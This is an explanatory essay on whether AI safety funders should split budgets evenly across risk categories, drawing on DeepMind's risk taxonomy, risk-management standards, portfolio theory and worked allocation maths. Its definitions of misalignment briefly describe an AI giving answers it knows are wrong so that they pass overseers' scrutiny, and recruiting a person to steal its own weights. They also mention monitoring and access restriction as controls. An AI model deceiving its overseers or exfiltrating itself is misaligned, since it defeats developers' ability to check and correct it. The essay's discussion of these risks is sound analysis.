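# Dividing AI safety resources evenly across risks, and the objection that this overweights some of them

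## What is an even split across AI risks, and what is the objection to it?

AI safety is the work of preventing serious harm from artificial intelligence. Governments, companies and charitable foundations pay for it, but they have limited money, trained researchers' time, and computing power for training and testing AI systems. The possible harms differ in kind. A criminal might use an AI system to attack a power station, a system might deceive the company that built it, or a whole society might come to depend on AI in ways that nobody chose. A funder who cares about more than one of these harms has to decide how to divide its resources among them.

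An even split divides the budget equally among the kinds of AI risk, so that each of N kinds receives 1/N. It is also called a 1/N split or, more loosely, a balanced split. A funder can apply it without estimating how large any of the risks is, and every risk gets some money. Critics object that it overweights some risks, giving small or unlikely ones more than they deserve at the expense of the rest. Overweighting a risk means giving it a larger share than some stated rule would, so nobody can check the objection until the critic names that rule.

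### The four risk categories

A risk category is a group of possible harms from AI that a funder budgets for as one item. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda from the AI laboratory Google DeepMind, distinguishes four. The agenda is for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system that would match or beat 99% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. It covers only harms big enough to damage humanity significantly.

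Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as a hacker using it to attack critical infrastructure. Misalignment is an AI system acting in ways it knows its developers did not intend. A system might give answers that it knows are wrong but that pass its overseers' scrutiny. "Knows" is used broadly here to cover anything that the system or its training process contains, including biases the system could not put into words. Mistakes are harms an AI system causes without realising it. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a transmission line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance. Structural risks arise from the interaction of many people, organisations or AI systems. No single one is at fault, so correcting one person or system would not have prevented the harm. Shah and colleagues' examples include a gradual loss of human control as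 AI systems take over political and economic responsibilities, and surveillance that keeps dictatorships stable.

Shah and colleagues group risks by the remedy they require. A cyberattack counts as misuse if a person orders it and as misalignment if the system launches it against its developers' wishes, because defending against a hostile person takes different work from defending against a misaligned system. This grouping is convenient for planning research but less so for accounting, since the four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". A misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), which would be both misuse and misalignment. Some remedies overlap too. Monitoring is listed as a defence against both, so a funder who pays for research on monitoring has to choose which heading to charge it to, and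 the choice changes how even the budget looks.

### Four rules for dividing a budget

Expected harm is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A 6% chance of losing 100 lives and a 60% chance of losing 10 both have an expected harm of 6 lives. Expected value is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability, and expected harm counts only the harmful ones.

Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend on three risk categories whose expected harms are 6, 3 and 1. The figures are invented; expert estimates of the real ones are another matter. Three of the rules give definite answers:

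| Risk category | Expected harm | Even split | Proportional split | Concentrated split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 6 | 33.3 | 60 | 100 |
| Middle | 3 | 33.3 | 30 | 0 |
| Small | 1 | 33.3 | 10 | 0 |

The proportional split gives each category a share of the budget equal to its share of the total expected harm. The large risk accounts for 6 of the 10 units of harm, or 60%, so it gets 60 units of money. The concentrated split puts all or nearly all of the budget into the category that the funder judges best to work on. The table assumes this is the large risk, but it could be another. If one unit of money removes 1% of the large risk, it prevents 0.06 units of harm. If it removes 3% of the middle risk, it prevents 0.09 units, so the middle risk is the better target even though it is half the size.

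Under the remaining rule, the equal-marginal-return split, the last dollar in every funded category does the same expected good. A funder finds this split by trial, moving money between categories until no transfer helps. For example, if the last dollar spent on misuse prevents more harm than the last dollar spent on mistakes, the funder moves a dollar from mistakes to misuse. The table has no column for this rule because the figures 6, 3 and 1 give the size of each risk but not how much spending would reduce it. The rule spreads a budget across categories only when returns diminish, meaning each further dollar spent on a category achieves less than the one before. If returns are constant and one category offers more than the others, every dollar goes to that category, as in the concentrated split.

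Compared with the proportional split, the even split overweights the small risk by 23.3 units and the middle one by 3.3, and it underweights the large risk by the sum of the two. The small risk gets 33.3 units of budget per unit of expected harm, six times as much as the large risk, which gets 5.6.

The even split overweights the small risk by more if the concentrated split is the standard. A proportional budget also overweights the small risk by that standard, since it gives 10 units to a category that should get none. Someone who objects that the even split wastes money on small risks may therefore favor either proportional or concentrated spending, and on the second view proportional spending is wasteful too.

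### The objection, premise by premise

Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Risk categories differ in how likely they are and how severe they would be, so they differ in expected harm.
2. Spending on a category should follow its expected harm.
3. Under an even split, a category's share depends only on how many categories there are.
4. Therefore, unless all the categories happen to have the same expected harm, an even split gives the small ones too much and the large ones too little.

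The third premise is true by definition. The first is a factual claim, and it would be a strange coincidence if it were false. Shah and colleagues judge severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. Within misuse, help with chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons research seems to them less dangerous than help with biological research, because in biology attack seems easier than defence, infections can spread, and the barrier to entry is relatively low. They add that the relative size of the biological risk remains very uncertain. These judgments are informed but not quantified. Even so, it would be hard to defend the even split by denying every such difference.

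"Small" in the conclusion has to mean small in expected harm, and an unlikely risk can have a higher expected harm than a likely one. A 1% chance of a harm of size 1,000 has an expected harm of 10, while a 90% chance of a harm of size 10 has an expected harm of 9. So the argument doesn't justify a funder dropping a risk merely because it is improbable, although people who put the objection briefly tend to treat improbable risks as small.

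Most of the dispute is about the second premise. Read literally, it recommends the proportional split. That makes it flawed, because the purpose of the spending is to reduce harm, and matching the distribution of harm is at best a means to that. Suppose no amount of money could reduce the large risk in the table. The proportional split would then waste 60 units and the even split 33.3, so the even split would leave more money for risks that a funder can reduce.

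An objector can repair this argument by starting instead from the premise that each unit of money should go where it prevents the most expected harm. Size still matters, because removing the same percentage of a larger risk prevents more harm, but so does how much the money reduces each risk. If one unit removes 0.1% of whichever category receives it, the gain is 0.006 for the large risk and 0.001 for the small one, so spending it on the small risk does only a sixth as much good. The conclusion is then that, except by luck, moving some money from one category to another would prevent more harm than an even split, at no extra cost. This version is harder to answer than the one about proportions, because the critic does not need to believe in any particular set of shares, only to identify a transfer that would help and give reasons to trust the estimates behind it.

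### What risk managers recommend

Professional risk management seems the natural source for the second premise. Two voluntary guidance documents are relevant. *Risk management* (2018), also known as ISO 31000, comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a federation of national standards bodies. *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

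NIST defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, which is close to expected harm. It tells organisations to set priorities for policies and resources by "the assessed risk level and potential impact of an AI system". The highest risks call for the most urgent attention and the most thorough process, and a finding of low risk may justify a lower priority. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part of the framework that lists concrete tasks, calls for organisations to rank their documented risks for treatment by "impact, likelihood, and available resources or methods". The ranking therefore also depends on whether anyone knows what to do about the risk.

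ISO's procedure has more steps. An organisation analyses each risk's likelihood and consequences, along with other factors such as the effectiveness of existing controls and its confidence in the analysis. It compares the results with criteria it set in advance to decide where further action is necessary, and it may decide to do nothing more. If it acts, it weighs the benefits of each possible treatment against the costs, effort and disadvantages. Its plan should then state the order in which it will carry out the treatments. ISO advertises the standard as a help in allocating resources for risk treatment, but leaves the user to decide what share each risk gets.

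An even split conflicts with this guidance because it gives no risk priority over another. But NIST and ISO ask for a ranking, not proportional spending. A funder who gave the three risks in the table 50, 30 and 20 units would follow the ranking as well as one who gave them 60, 30 and 10. ISO does want risk management to be "proportionate", but it means that the procedures should fit the organisation's circumstances. NIST even uses a threshold instead of a proportion for the most serious risks, saying that an organisation should stop developing and deploying an AI system that presents an unacceptable level of risk until it can manage that risk. The standards thus support the repaired premise better than the literal one. Weighing a treatment's benefits against its costs is a step towards asking what the next unit of money would achieve.

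Their support is also indirect, because both documents are written for an organisation managing the risks it faces. NIST mostly has the organisation rank its own AI systems in particular uses. A foundation dividing research money between misuse and structural risks has a different problem, with less data and no product to withdraw. NIST also warns that an organisation's inability to measure a risk properly does not imply that the risk is high or low, so a critic can't conclude that a category is small because nobody has measured it. Neither text is final. NIST is revising its framework, and a committee draft of ISO's new standard, *Risk management* (2026), went to ballot in January 2026.

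### Spreading over risks and spreading over approaches

People who favour "a portfolio" in AI safety often mean a range of technical approaches, to which the objection does not apply. Krakovna (2017), in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research*, argued that different teams should work on the safety of advanced AI from different perspectives and under different assumptions, because nobody knows what future systems will look like. The differences she considered are all technical. One is whether advanced systems will resemble present ones, so that experiments on today's models carry over, or whether researchers should work from first principles. Another is whether researchers should write a safety concept such as "low impact" into the system directly or have the system learn it from human feedback. A third is whether a system built from many separate parts is easier to make safe than one trained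 as a whole. She judged a line of research worthwhile if it helped to cover the range of reasonable assumptions. She therefore defended the controversial programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which rested on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

The argument for backing several approaches is that one success may be enough. If three independent approaches to the same problem each have a 20% chance of working, a funder who backs all three has a 49% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.8³), compared with 20% for a funder who backs only one. This somewhat overstates the benefit of diversifying, because it assumes that each approach would still have a 20% chance with a third of the money. Even so, the approaches are substitutes, so a failure in one matters little if another succeeds. Risk categories are not substitutes, because even a perfect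 defence against misuse would not reduce the danger from misaligned systems. Krakovna's argument therefore gives no direct reason to spread money across categories, let alone evenly. She did not call for equal shares among approaches either. The closest she came was suggesting in passing that grantmakers might hold a lottery among proposals that passed a quality filter.

Krakovna is also a core contributor to the DeepMind paper, which shows that the two positions are compatible. Shah and colleagues focus on two of the four categories and spread their effort across several approaches within them. Against misalignment, they plan to train models to pursue the intended goals and, in case that fails, to monitor them and restrict their access, as a company would guard against an untrustworthy employee. They also think slower, more theoretical research is worth investing in, though their own agenda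 leaves it out.

### Who comes close to defending a balanced split

No major AI laboratory, standards body or funder appears to have defended a literally even split across risk categories. The closest argument is that two of the categories, misalignment and misuse, are both too serious to neglect. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks and that aligned AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, since a system that faithfully serves its users also serves malicious ones. They add that many current alignment techniques plausibly make misuse more dangerous, though other techniques could in principle avoid this. They favor limiting the danger through robustness, AI control methods and, above all, good governance. Their argument supports addressing both risks, but not necessarily equally, because two severe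 risks can still differ tenfold in expected harm.

DeepMind's choice of focus is further from an even split, and the reasons for it are more varied than the objection suggests. It leaves out mistakes mainly because Shah and colleagues think they are unlikely to cause severe harm. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human error extremely rare (they concede that "severe" is a high bar), and they expect it to work about as well for errors by machines. Defences that can withstand a deliberate attacker should also stop most accidents. Their other reason is that many people are already working to make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems make fewer mistakes. The argument is weakest where people relax precautions under pressure, and Shah and colleagues name military uses as one such setting. The other exception is an AI system that invents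 a dangerous technology without recognising the danger.

They leave out structural risks, which they call "a much bigger category", because each risk often needs its own remedy, and the remedies tend to be new norms or institutions, which an AI developer is badly placed to supply. They describe governance as at least as important as the technical work. The omission therefore doesn't imply that structural risks are minor, and a government or foundation that is good at building institutions could accept all of this reasoning and still put most of its money into addressing them.

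The paper gives unequal space even to the two remaining categories, with about 14 pages on addressing misuse and 38 on addressing misalignment. Page counts are a poor guide to spending, and the paper contains no budget, so it doesn't show how much DeepMind spends on each.

The case of structural risks also shows that "an even split" is ambiguous. It can describe one funder's budget or all funders' combined spending, and the two can be divided differently. If other funders already spend 60, 20 and 10 units on the large, middle and small risks in the table, a newcomer with 10 more can make the total exactly proportional, at 60, 30 and 10, by putting all 10 into the middle risk. Dividing the 10 evenly would instead make the total about 63, 23 and 13, leaving the middle risk short of its proportional share.

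## Do investors' reasons for diversifying apply to reducing risk?

Investors diversify to avoid a bad overall result, which is less likely if their holdings do badly at different times. This reasoning doesn't require the holdings to be substitutes, so it looks better suited to risk categories than the argument for backing several technical approaches, which is that one success would be enough.

### Markowitz's rule

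The standard account of why investors diversify comes from Markowitz's *Portfolio Selection* (1952). He first considered an investor who cares only about expected return. She does best by putting all her money into the security with the highest expected return, and if several tie, any mixture of them is just as good. A diversified portfolio is therefore never better for her than the best single security. Markowitz thought this was enough to reject the rule of maximising expected return, because "diversification is both observed and sensible".

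Markowitz's alternative adds a second quantity, variance, which is the average squared distance between the actual return and the expected one. The investor wants a high expected return and a low variance. A portfolio is efficient if she can't improve it on one count without making it worse on the other. Markowitz told her to pick an efficient portfolio, but let her decide how much expected return to give up for a lower variance.

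The variance of a mixture depends on how its parts move together. The covariance of two returns is the average product of their distances from their expected values. It is positive if they tend to rise and fall together, negative if one tends to rise when the other falls, and zero if they are independent. If a share w of the money goes into the first security and the rest into the second, the variance of the whole is

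w² × V₁ + (1 − w)² × V₂ + 2w(1 − w) × C

where V₁ and V₂ are the two variances and C is the covariance.

Suppose that $100 in either of two securities gains $30 or loses $10 with equal probability. The expected gain is $10, each outcome is $20 away from it, and the variance is 20², or 400. If an investor puts $50 into each and the returns are independent, she gains $30 a quarter of the time, loses $10 a quarter of the time, and gains $10 half the time. Her expected gain is still $10, but the variance falls to 0.25 × 400 + 0.25 × 400, or 200. If the securities always rose and fell together, the covariance would be 400 and splitting the money would not reduce the variance. If one always rose when the other fell, the covariance would be −400 and she would gain exactly $10 every time.

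The shares are equal here only because the two securities are alike. If the second had the same expected gain but a variance of 100, an even split would have a variance of 125, higher than that of the second security alone. The lowest possible variance, 80, comes from putting 20% into the first and 80% into the second. Markowitz also denied that the number of holdings makes a portfolio well diversified. Railway companies tend to do badly at the same time, so an investor is safer with a mix of railways, utilities and mines than with sixty railways. He allowed that one security might have such a high return and low variance that an investor should hold nothing else, though he thought this unusual.

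So portfolio theory doesn't recommend a 1/N split as such. It also requires reasonable estimates of returns and covariances. Markowitz suggested starting from past figures and adjusting them by judgment, but a funder has no comparable record of AI catastrophes. The more basic question is whether a funder should dislike variance at all.

### Why a small donor might fund only one thing

A risk-neutral person cares only about expected value, while a risk-averse person will give up some expected value to narrow the range of outcomes. A risk-neutral investor would be indifferent between the two portfolios with variances of 400 and 200. If one security offered a slightly higher expected return than the other, she would put all her money into it.

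The economist Steven Landsburg thinks that charitable donors should behave like this. In *Giving your all* (1997), he imagined someone choosing between CARE, which fights hunger, and the American Cancer Society. If she has decided that CARE is the better place for her money, learning that a stranger had also given to CARE would not change her mind. But her own first $100 affects CARE's needs in the same way as a stranger's $100. If the stranger's gift is no reason to send her money elsewhere, neither is her own, so her second $100 should also go to CARE.

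The harm a small donation prevents is roughly proportional to its size. Suppose other people already spend $10 million on each of two AI risks, and a donor has $1,000 to add. Her money would prevent 5 units of harm if she spent it all on the first risk, 4 if she spent it all on the second, and 4.5 if she split it evenly. No split would prevent more than 5. Her gift could change the ranking only by reducing the return on the first risk by a fifth, but it would increase spending on that risk by only 0.01%. According to Econlib (2008), a donor would have to be both extremely rich and extremely generous to turn the most important cause into the second most important. *Philanthropic diversification*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes an exception for very large gifts and for gifts to very small charities.

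Wealth is different because an investor's gains all go to the same person. Her first $50,000 may pay for food and housing and her next $50,000 for a better car. The people a safety project protects matter just as much even if another project has already protected someone else. If the projects prevent equally serious harms, the second unit of harm prevented is worth as much as the first.

Many people resist this conclusion because they are unsure which project is best. *Ozy vs. Scott on Charity Baskets* (Slate Star Codex, 2014) includes the argument that donors should give to several charities in case one is run by crooks. Suppose two equally promising charities each have an independent 10% chance of being run by crooks. A donor who gives everything to one has a 10% chance of wasting it all. If she splits the money evenly, she has a 1% chance of wasting it all and an 18% chance of wasting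 half. She wastes 10% on average either way, so splitting is an advantage only if she is risk-averse.

Another criticism of Landsburg is that he assumed donors have a fixed total to give away. Salmon wrote in *On giving to charity* that he knew of nobody who gives like that. If a second cause attracts money that the donor would otherwise have spent on herself, supporting it takes nothing from the first. This is a fair criticism of how Landsburg describes donors, but it does less to answer the objection to an even split, which is about how to divide a budget already set aside. It would matter to a fund that could raise more money by offering its donors several risks to work on.

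The argument also doesn't imply that everyone will end up funding the same thing. Giving What We Can's *Should you only donate to one charity* points out that once the best charity has all the money it can use, later donors should move on to the next. Donations then spread across several charities, though not necessarily evenly, without anyone aiming for variety.

### Two sources of risk aversion

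People can turn down a gamble for two different reasons. The philosopher Lara Buchak illustrates them in *Risk and Tradeoffs* with two people who would both rather have $50 than a coin-flip for $0 or $100. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he doesn't want to risk ending up with nothing.

Standard expected-utility theory, which tells people to maximise the average value of outcomes to them, can explain Bob's choice only by supposing that the second $50 is worth less to him, as it is to Alice. Landsburg's argument rules out Alice's reason for a donor, at least while the harms are equally serious and the donor's gift is small, so a defender of spreading donations needs Bob's reason instead.

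James Snowden thinks that Bob's reason is legitimate only when Bob is choosing for himself. In *Should we give to more than one charity?* (2019), Snowden argues that when our choices affect other people's welfare rather than our own, we should reject risk aversion and maximise expected welfare. To see the appeal of this view, suppose that 22 people are in danger, and a funder can either save a random 10 of them or take an even chance of saving all 22 or none. The first option gives each person a 45% chance of survival and the gamble gives each a 50% chance, so all 22 would want the funder to gamble. If she saves 10 because she dislikes risk, she lowers each person's chance of survival.

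The example is less convincing for a catastrophe such as human extinction, which many people would consider worse than the sum of the individual deaths. But a risk-neutral funder can agree with them and still maximise expected value, by counting the additional loss as part of the size of the harm.

Snowden (2015) argued in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences ...* that a purely altruistic donor making a single choice should give to one charity. He conceded that over a longer period, caution may be part of a reasonable strategy for staying motivated to give. A foundation whose board would lose patience after a decade without visible results might reason similarly. That would justify funding some dependable projects, but it wouldn't require one in every risk category.

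### Buchak's alternative

Buchak thinks rationality allows more than one attitude to risk. In her theory, a person decides how much she values each outcome, how likely each outcome is, and how much risk of a worse outcome she will accept for a chance of a better one. A risk function r represents the third decision. It turns each probability p into a weight between 0 and 1, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1, and never falls as p rises.

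For a gamble with a worse outcome worth a and a better outcome worth b, where the better one has probability p, risk-weighted expected utility is

a + r(p) × (b − a)

She starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by r(p). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a coin flip for $0 or $100 is worth 0 + 0.5² × 100, or $25, to someone who values every dollar equally. With more than two outcomes, she adds each improvement from one outcome to the next, weighted by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

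Buchak argues that the standard theory is too narrow, partly on the basis of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. No way of valuing the three sums makes both choices maximise expected utility. Buchak's theory allows both if the step from 99% to 100% carries more weight than the step from 10% to 11%. With r(p) = p², it carries about nine times as much. The puzzle shows that many people choose this way, but not that they are right to, and it concerns prizes for oneself.

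Still, if the theory is right, it can justify spreading. Suppose that each of two research programmes has an independent 50% chance of working, and that a successful programme would prevent 100 units of harm with the whole budget or 50 with half of it. The expected reduction is 50 whether the funder backs one programme or splits the budget evenly. With r(p) = p², putting everything into one programme is worth 25. Splitting the budget gives a 75% chance of preventing at least 50 units and a 25% chance of preventing 100, so it is worth 0.75² × 50 + 0.25² × 50, or about 31. The funder would still prefer an even split to backing the first programme alone if a success in the second prevented up to a third less harm. But equal shares are no longer best once the programmes differ. If the second is 20% less effective, the best split is 44% to the first and 56% to the second, so that a success in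 either prevents the same amount of harm.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, defends spreading on such grounds, but her simplest case, like the example, assumes that nothing else in the world is uncertain. That may be nearly true for an investor whose wealth is all in securities, but a funder's projects are a small part of what determines how the world turns out.

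### Wanting to achieve something and wanting the world to go well

A funder may be averse to the risk that her own money achieves nothing or to the risk that the world goes badly. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) shows that these two kinds of risk aversion can lead to opposite choices.

Greaves and colleagues describe Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and is considering two charities, one that supplies bednets against malaria and one that treats children for worms. He thinks each has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run, though the bednets have a slightly higher expected value. Splitting the money cuts the chance that he achieves nothing from 50% to perhaps 25%. They call this motive for splitting difference-making risk aversion, because it concerns how much good he does himself. Aversion to risk in how well the world goes gives no similar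 reason to split.

Their main example shows how the first attitude can lead a donor astray. Without her help, the world will have a value of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. Option A adds 10 in either case. Option B adds nothing on heads and slightly more than 20, say 21, on tails. The world is then equally likely to end up at 10 or 20 under A, and equally likely to end up at 10 or 21 under B. B is better for the world on any reasonable view, since its worse outcome is the same as A's and its better outcome is higher. Yet a donor who wants to be sure of achieving something may choose A, because under B she has an even chance of contributing nothing.

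The problem can be worse with several donors. In another example, each of two people can choose a safe project that saves two lives but does slight harm, or a risky one that saves either four or none. Exactly one of the two risky projects will succeed. If both people choose the risky option, they save four lives for certain. If each is averse to the risk of saving nobody, both choose the safe option, and they still save four lives but do avoidable harm. Foundations funding AI safety could make the same mistake if each wanted a balanced record of successes.

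Greaves and colleagues conclude that such preferences are not purely benevolent. They do not call them morally wrong, and they admit that the argument from the two donors is not conclusive. Someone might care about what she personally achieves because she wants her life to be meaningful. That is understandable in a private donor, but it is a poor defence of a budget whose stated purpose is to reduce harm from AI.

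### Aversion to catastrophe

If a funder is averse to the world going badly, whether she should fund work on every risk depends on what her money does.

In a simple example, the world has a 10% chance of losing 100 units of value and a 50% chance of losing 10, and at most one of these losses can happen. A funder could spend her whole budget to lower the first probability by 1 percentage point or the second by 10 points, and half the budget would achieve half as much. The expected benefit is 1 unit however she divides the money. The table compares three ways of dividing the budget, using r(p) = p² for the risk-weighted figures.

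| | All on the large loss | Half on each | All on the small loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm prevented | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of the world's outcome (825 without spending) | 754 | 799 | 844 |
| Gain in the world's risk-weighted value | 1.71 | 1.28 | 0.90 |
| Risk-weighted value of the funder's own contribution | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.10 |

A funder who is averse to catastrophe has reason to concentrate on the large loss. Under Buchak's theory, such a funder would do so even if work on the large loss prevented only a little more than half as much expected harm as work on the small one. Markowitz's rule ranks the budgets in the same order if the portfolio is taken to be the whole world. Spending on the small loss raises the variance, because it improves the average and leaves the worst outcome further below that average.

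A funder who fears achieving nothing spends everything on preventing the small loss, where she has a 10% chance of making a difference instead of 1%. Splitting the budget in half ranks second on both views. Splitting reduces risk in the example of the two research programmes because either might fail, and half the money still buys half of a success. Here the money slightly changes the probability of a single event, and splitting it doesn't offer that protection.

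Buchak reaches a similar result for what she calls existential insurance, which is spending that makes a massively bad event less likely. A risk-avoidant person prefers it to a modest, dependable improvement with the same expected value. This doesn't always hold, and Greaves and colleagues warn that aversion to risk in the world's value can sometimes weaken the case for reducing catastrophic risk. But risk aversion is no general reason to spend more on small risks. If anything, it adds to the objection that an even split overweights them.

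### Where a reason to spread remains

Uncertainty about which programmes will work could still justify splitting a budget if the large risk had several promising programmes, or if two risks were about equally severe. But the benefit is slight for a small funder. In the example with two research programmes, splitting the budget cuts the standard deviation of the harm prevented from 50 to about 35. If the world's outcome already has a standard deviation of 1,000 for unrelated reasons, the total standard deviation falls only from 1,001.2 to 1,000.6. Buchak accepts that when the background is uncertain enough, and extreme outcomes are likely enough, even a risk-avoidant donor should choose the charity with the higher expected value.

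Diversifying benefits all funders taken together more, because their combined spending can noticeably change the overall outcome. But this doesn't mean that each funder should split its own budget. Buchak considers a risk-avoidant donor who knows that others are giving far more to one charity than to another that looks just as good. The donor should give everything to the second charity, because that makes the combined giving more balanced.

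Snowden accepts that in realistic cases there may be good reasons to support several charities that are compatible with maximising expected utility. He thinks the most persuasive of these apply to large grant-making institutions and rarely to ordinary donors. A foundation that supplies much of a field's money can use up the best opportunities in one risk category before it has spent its budget. It then has a reason to spend the rest on other categories, even if it is risk-neutral.

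## How should a budget be divided when each risk has diminishing returns?

A funder big enough to use up the best opportunities in one risk category has to decide when to move on to the next. The right point depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises. For two common return curves, a few lines of algebra give the exact best share for each risk and show how much is lost by splitting evenly instead.

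### The equal-marginal-return rule

The marginal return of a category is the expected harm that one more dollar there would prevent. This return falls as the category's funding grows, so moving money from a category with a lower return to one with a higher return brings their returns closer together. If a category still has the lower return after losing its last dollar, it gets nothing.

For any number of categories, write xᵢ for the spending on category i, fᵢ(xᵢ) for the expected harm that this spending prevents, and B for the budget. The funder wants the largest total f₁(x₁) + … + fₙ(xₙ) that she can get while x₁ + … + xₙ = B. At the best split there is a number λ such that

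fᵢ′(xᵢ) = λ for every category that gets money, and fᵢ′(0) ≤ λ for every category that gets none

where fᵢ′ is the marginal return. λ is also what one more dollar of budget would achieve.

The rule assumes that spending on one category leaves the returns in the others unchanged, and that returns diminish from the first dollar. The second assumption fails if a category has a start-up cost. If the cheapest useful team on structural risks costs 15 units, a share of 10 buys nothing. The funder then has to compare the best budget without that category to the best budget that gives it at least 15 units.

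At least one large grantmaker tries to follow the rule. *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* (Oehlsen 2024) describes how Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, divides its money for global health and wellbeing. Where they can, its staff measure reductions in early death, illness and material deprivation in a single unit. They fund the areas with the highest return per dollar and move money whenever it would do more good elsewhere.

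AI safety has no such unit. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor has been Jaan Tallinn, relies on judgment instead. According to its *SFF-2021-H2 S-process recommendations announcement*, each recommender specifies a marginal value function for every application, estimating how much good each further dollar would do. The recommenders discuss these functions with one another and then adjust them, and the donors decide how far to defer to each recommender. The functions are based on opinion, but they estimate the value of the next dollar, as the rule requires.

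### Logarithmic returns

If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the spending on a category achieves the same further amount. Going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $1 million to $2 million. The total benefit, on a convenient scale, is

w₁ ln x₁ + w₂ ln x₂ + … + wₙ ln xₙ

where wᵢ is the weight of category i. A category's weight is its share of the total harm reduction that a given percentage increase in all spending would bring, so the weights sum to 1.

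The marginal return in category i is wᵢ/xᵢ. Setting this equal to λ gives xᵢ = wᵢ/λ. Because the weights sum to 1 and the amounts sum to B, λ is 1/B. So xᵢ = wᵢB, which means the best share of the budget for each category is its weight.

The three risks have expected harms of 6, 3 and 1. If doubling the spending on any of them would remove 5% of its expected harm, the doublings would prevent 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05 units of harm, which gives weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The best split of a budget of 100 is 60, 30 and 10, in proportion to expected harm.

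So the literal form of the objection, that spending should be proportional to expected harm, is correct in this case. But it holds only if returns are logarithmic and the risks are equally tractable, meaning that the same percentage increase in spending removes the same percentage of each risk. Suppose instead that doubling the spending on each risk would remove 2% of the large risk, 8% of the middle one and 4% of the small one. This would prevent 0.12, 0.24 and 0.04 units of expected harm, so the weights would be 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. The middle risk should then get twice as much money as the large one, although it is half the size.

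### What an even split costs

With logarithmic returns, the price of an even split has a simple formula. The best split gives category i the amount wᵢB, for a total benefit of

ln B + w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ

An even split gives every category B/n, for a total benefit of ln B − ln n. The difference between the two is

D = ln n + w₁ ln w₁ + … + wₙ ln wₙ

An even split does as much good as the best split of some smaller budget, so D can be expressed as an amount of money. Cutting a budget to a fraction k of its size lowers the benefit by −ln k, which equals D when k = exp(−D). An even split of B therefore does as much good as the best split of B × exp(−D), and the funder has in effect wasted the remaining B × (1 − exp(−D)).

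For weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, D is 1.099 − 0.306 − 0.361 − 0.230, or about 0.20. Since exp(−0.20) is about 0.82, the even split wastes about 18% of the budget. The cost depends heavily on how unequal the weights are:

| Weights | D | Share of the budget that an even split wastes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.35, 0.25 | 0.02 | 2% |
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.20 | 18% |
| 0.9, 0.09, 0.01 | 0.74 | 52% |

An even split among n categories can never waste more than 1 − 1/n of the budget, or two thirds for three categories, because the best category still gets 1/n of the money. If the weights differ only modestly, the objection is correct but matters little. If one category has nine tenths of the weight, an even split wastes half the budget.

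The same method works for any other split if D is replaced with the sum of wᵢ ln(wᵢ/sᵢ), where sᵢ is category i's share of the budget. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a rough split of 50, 30 and 20 wastes only 4%, so getting the order right and the sizes roughly right recovers most of what the even split loses. Putting 98% into the large risk and 1% into each of the others wastes 62%, more than three times as much as the even split. If the middle risk is the most tractable, so that the weights are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1, a split proportional to the sizes of the risks wastes 19% and the even split 18%. A critic of the even split who knows the sizes of the risks but not their tractability can therefore recommend a slightly worse budget.

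Assuming logarithmic returns exaggerates the harm of neglecting a category. As spending approaches zero, the marginal return rises without limit, so the optimal split always includes some money for every category, even a trivial one. The assumption is reasonable for a category that already has some funding, but a funder can't use it to decide whether to leave one out altogether.

### Power-law returns

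A power law is less forgiving of small risks. The total benefit is now

v₁x₁ᵃ + v₂x₂ᵃ + … + vₙxₙᵃ

where vᵢ is the good that the first unit of money does in category i, and a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is close to 1, returns hardly diminish. If it is close to 0, they diminish very fast. The marginal return in category i is a × vᵢ × xᵢᵃ⁻¹. Setting this equal to λ and solving for xᵢ shows that

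the best xᵢ is proportional to vᵢ^(1/(1−a))

The exponent 1/(1−a) is always greater than 1, so it increases the relative differences between categories. If a is 0.5, the exponent is 2, and a category that is six times as good a target as another should get 36 times as much money. As a falls towards 0, the exponent falls towards 1 and the best shares approach those for logarithmic returns.

The results below use v = 6, 3 and 1 for the three risks. "Waste" again means the part of the budget that the funder would not have needed if she had divided the rest in the best way.

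| Returns | Effect of ten times the money | Best shares (%) | Waste from an even split | Waste from spending all on the large risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | Depends on the starting level | 60, 30, 10 | 18% | 100% |
| a = 0.3 | 2 times the good | 69, 26, 5 | 23% | 58% |
| a = 0.5 | 3.2 times the good | 78, 20, 2 | 28% | 22% |
| a = 0.8 | 6.3 times the good | 97, 3, 0 | 37% | 1% |

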